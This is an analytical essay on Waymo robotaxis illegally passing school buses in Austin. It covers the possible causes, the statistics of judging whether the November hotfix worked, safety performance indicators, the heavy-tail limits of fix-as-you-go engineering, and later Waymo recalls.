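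The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, another vehicle went past. The assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, the vehicle behind followed it, and nobody crashed.

This car waited and asked for help, then moved off because a person gave it the wrong answer, not because it was blocking the bus, so the November hotfix could have been working perfectly. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, which could include the video the assistant saw, the wording of the question or the time allowed for an answer. If a company reused such wrong answers as training labels, it would also teach its detector that a loading bus was not loading.

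The Atlanta case may have had another cause. Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its position, as TechCrunch reported in *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. A count of violations does not distinguish between these events, even though they need different repairs.

| Cause | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software moves the car out of the bus's way | Events behind the recall | Give waiting for a school bus priority, as the hotfix did |
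| The lights and stop arm are out of view | Atlanta, by Waymo's account | Treat any stopped school bus as loading until the car can see otherwise |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | Austin, 12 January | Better video, more training or a second opinion |

The recalled fault, in which a car was stopped or stopping and then moved off, may not be the only one. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said some cars did not stop at all before passing, which does not obviously fit that fault.

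Some violations may also have happened before the car involved had the relevant software. The district complained that five of its 19 cases came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. But Waymo started installing the hotfix that day and took until the 17th, so some of those cars may still have had the old version. Austin's count starts with the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin, but the August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so any violations in the first weeks of term may have had a cause other than that release.

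Only the software version each car was running at the time can settle this. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that version, the role of remote assistance, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

### The data collection in December

In early December the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and recorded for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

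Those violations do not show that the session was useless, because recordings can help prevent violations only after engineers have diagnosed the problem and changed, tested and installed the software. Waymo was still reviewing the data in January. The company described the session as covering "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was looking for perception problems as well as the faulty decision it had already corrected.

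Seven buses in one car park are also too small a sample to establish a low failure rate, though they can reveal that a certain manufacturer's lights confuse the detector. A car park also lacks the hills, low sun and impatient drivers of a school run.

### Testing whether the violations fell

If violations occur independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is e^(−λt). If the rate were still 1.5 a week after the change, the chance of seeing none would be 22% over one week and 5% over two. Two weeks without a violation are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen, but not that it has fallen far. Showing with 95% confidence that it had fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week or less, would take 20 weeks without a violation.

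These have to be weeks in which the failure could have happened. Statisticians call the number of opportunities for the failure the exposure. In Austin, it depends on the number of school days, how many Waymo cars are driving at those hours, and how often they meet a stopped bus.

The district recorded five violations after the hotfix, between 20 November and mid-January. That period covers about eight calendar weeks but only about five school weeks, excluding Thanksgiving and the winter holiday.

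| Assumed exposure | Violations expected at the old rate | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight full weeks | 12 | 2% |
| Five school weeks | 7.5 | 24% |
| Five school weeks, with half as many cars again | 11.25 | 3% |

Counting calendar weeks makes the hotfix look successful. Most of that evidence disappears when only school weeks are counted, since five violations could easily occur by chance at the old rate. The evidence would return if Waymo had meanwhile increased its Austin fleet by half. Uncertainty in the old rate, which comes from only 19 events, weakens the evidence further, as does the possibility that violations cluster, for instance at one awkward bus stop.

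A rate per encounter would avoid most of these problems. Suppose that before the hotfix, Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week and passed an average of 1.5 of them. They would have failed once in 2,000 encounters, and the team could compare that rate with the one after the update, even across holidays and changes in fleet size. Waymo can presumably calculate the rate from its logs, but the district can't, because its cameras are there to record violations rather than every encounter.

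Comparisons with human drivers need the same correction. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, compared with 24 for Waymo, or about one for every 300. Assuming both figures cover the same period, Waymo's cars did worse than other drivers if they made up less than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but nobody has published that share.

Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo's cars, which kept reoffending, with the people cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom were not cited again. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person encounters few school buses in a semester, while the software that drives every Waymo car encounters a great many. But shared software should have an advantage, because a correction can reach every car in 12 days, so repeated violations of the same kind need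 an explanation.

### What Waymo and the regulator said a year later

In January 2026, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update" and that its cars had one twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers did. Injuring a pedestrian is more serious than a traffic violation, but this figure does not measure how the cars behave around school buses.

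On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query replaced NHTSA's first investigation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the phrase "a large number of reported incidents" from NHTSA's document, RQ26006. Most of these incidents came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

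That majority is weak evidence that the November update failed to reduce the rate of incidents, unless the exposure before and after it is also known. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, but suppose there were 12 incidents in the nine school weeks before the update was complete and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it. More than half would have come afterwards, even though the rate had fallen from 1.3 a week to 0.5. The majority does show that the update did not end the problem.

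Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that record is complete, it is much stronger evidence than anything from the first winter. At the old Austin rate, about 30 violations would be expected in the period's roughly 20 school weeks, and the chance of none would be practically zero. But a citation requires a camera, a reviewer and a police decision, so the bus video is worth checking for passings that were not cited.

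Even if the incidents had stopped completely since March, that would not show that the November hotfix worked, because Waymo may also have changed the driving software again, retrained its remote assistants, or routed cars away from buses. Which change helped hardly matters for the safety of children in Austin, but it matters for the recall query, which concerns the original remedy, and for engineers, who need to know which repair to keep when they next rewrite the software.

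### Safety performance indicators

A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding before a release what it will measure. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to one claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt and someone must investigate. An ordinary performance figure, such as total miles driven without a crash, may be useful to managers but does not test any particular claim.

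The different causes of the school bus violations call for different indicators:

| Claim | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The car stays stopped while a school bus is loading | Passings per 10,000 encounters with a loading bus |
| The car recognises a loading bus in time | Share of buses in reviewed recordings that it recognised too late to stop |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | Wrong answers per 1,000 answers that a second person has reviewed |

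The last indicator can warn of a problem before any car passes a bus. Suppose assistants answer 1,000 questions about school buses in a month, and reviewers find five wrong answers. If the cars happened to remain stopped in all five cases, the number of passings would still be zero, but the claim about the assistants would already be in doubt.

The fleet needs enough exposure to test each limit. By the rule of three, the cars must encounter 30,000 loading buses without passing any to show that they pass fewer than one in 10,000. Until then, the company should report the indicator as undecided, not as green just because no car has passed a loading bus yet.

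Teams can also distort an indicator by driving less in the conditions it measures. If Waymo kept its cars away from schools, passings would fall to zero without any improvement in the software. The restriction might be sensible, but it would remove the evidence for the claim about staying stopped.

### The long tail of surprises

Each successful pass through the loop removes a known failure. Whether many passes make the system safe depends on how many kinds of failure remain and how often each occurs.

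Philip Koopman argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a team that drives, waits for a failure and fixes it will soon deal with the common surprises. But if most of the remaining risk comes from a huge number of surprises that are each extremely rare, the team will hardly ever meet the same one twice, and fixing them one by one will barely reduce the risk.

Two hypothetical fleets each encounter one dangerous surprise per 100,000 miles at first, and both teams permanently fix each kind of surprise as soon as they see it.

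| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once in 10 million miles | once in 10 billion miles |
| Kinds fixed after 50 million miles | about 99 | about 500 |
| Rate of surprises after the fixes | one in 15 million miles | one in 100,500 miles |

Fleet B's team has done five times as much repair work and achieved almost nothing. A larger fleet helps only up to a point. Driving 10 billion miles takes 96 years at two million miles a week. It would still take almost ten years if Waymo reached the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans and each car kept driving 1,000 miles a week.

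The Good–Turing estimate can help a team work out which of these fleets its own resembles. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N findings include N₁ that are the only one of their kind, the probability that the next finding will be of a new kind is about

N₁ / N.

If 12 of 400 findings are each the only one of their kind, about 3% of the next findings will be of a new kind. This is because each of those 12 would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 399. The count of 12 is partly luck, so a range of roughly 1.5% to 5% is a better estimate.

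With 500 findings recorded before any repairs, fleet A would have about three unique findings, which gives an estimate below 1%. Fleet B would have about 497, or 99%. The estimate therefore distinguishes the two fleets, even though they started with the same rate of surprises.

A repair stops its kind of failure from recurring, so a team that fixes each failure immediately will see each kind only once and conclude that nearly every failure is of a new kind. The team should keep counting situations in which the old version would have failed, such as encounters with dogs, even when the new version handles them.

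The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. If the team treats every passing of a school bus as the same kind, none of Austin's 24 violations is unique. If the team groups them by cause, the remote assistant's wrong answer may be the only one of its kind, which would suggest that more new kinds will appear. Grouping by cause is more useful because a repair normally addresses a cause.

Finally, the estimate is a share of findings and doesn't measure how often they happen or how much harm they do. If 400 findings came from 10 million miles, a new kind would appear about once every 830,000 miles. Most new kinds might be harmless, but a harmful one could be among those the monitors never detected.

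### How far one repair reaches

The main reply to Koopman's argument is that surprises are related. A team that retrains a detector on dogs, cows and deer has probably also improved its chances with goats. Simulation can add variants that no car has met. Suppose each repair in the fleet B example also covers 100 of the 100,000 kinds, chosen at random. After 500 repairs, about 61% of the original risk remains. If each repair covers 1,000 kinds, less than 1% remains. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far a repair generalises, which a team can measure by testing the repair on related situations held out of training.

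A system can also respond safely to something it does not recognise. The parking monitor stops for any solid object, so it does not need to identify what the object is. Koopman likewise argues that vehicles must detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe in it. This works well in a car park, but it would have helped less in Austin, where the car stopped as it should and the difficulty was deciding when to start again.

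In the two-fleet argument, I also assumed that repairs do no damage, but the August release shows that they can.

If each release removes a share s of the current failure rate and adds new failures at a rate b, the failure rate eventually settles at b/s. For example, if each release removes 20% of the failures and adds 0.02 per million miles, the rate settles at 0.1 per million miles, or one failure in 10 million miles. Halving the rate of new failures added by each release would halve that level, while releasing twice as often would only reach it sooner.

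Waymo's repair to its freeway driving may have been too narrow. In May 2026 the company restricted freeway trips "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", according to its construction-zone report to NHTSA, and it resumed them in June with new software. In November, days after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

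A second recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Austin police had raised problems with hand signals by January, according to coverage mentioned alongside FOX 7 Austin's school bus story.

If the cars entered the closed lanes in November for the same reason as in the spring, the June repair did not fix a known problem. If the reason was new, the repair may have worked, and the November cases would be evidence of additional rare kinds of failure. As with the school buses, Waymo would have to trace the cause of each incident to tell which explanation is right, because counting incidents is not enough.
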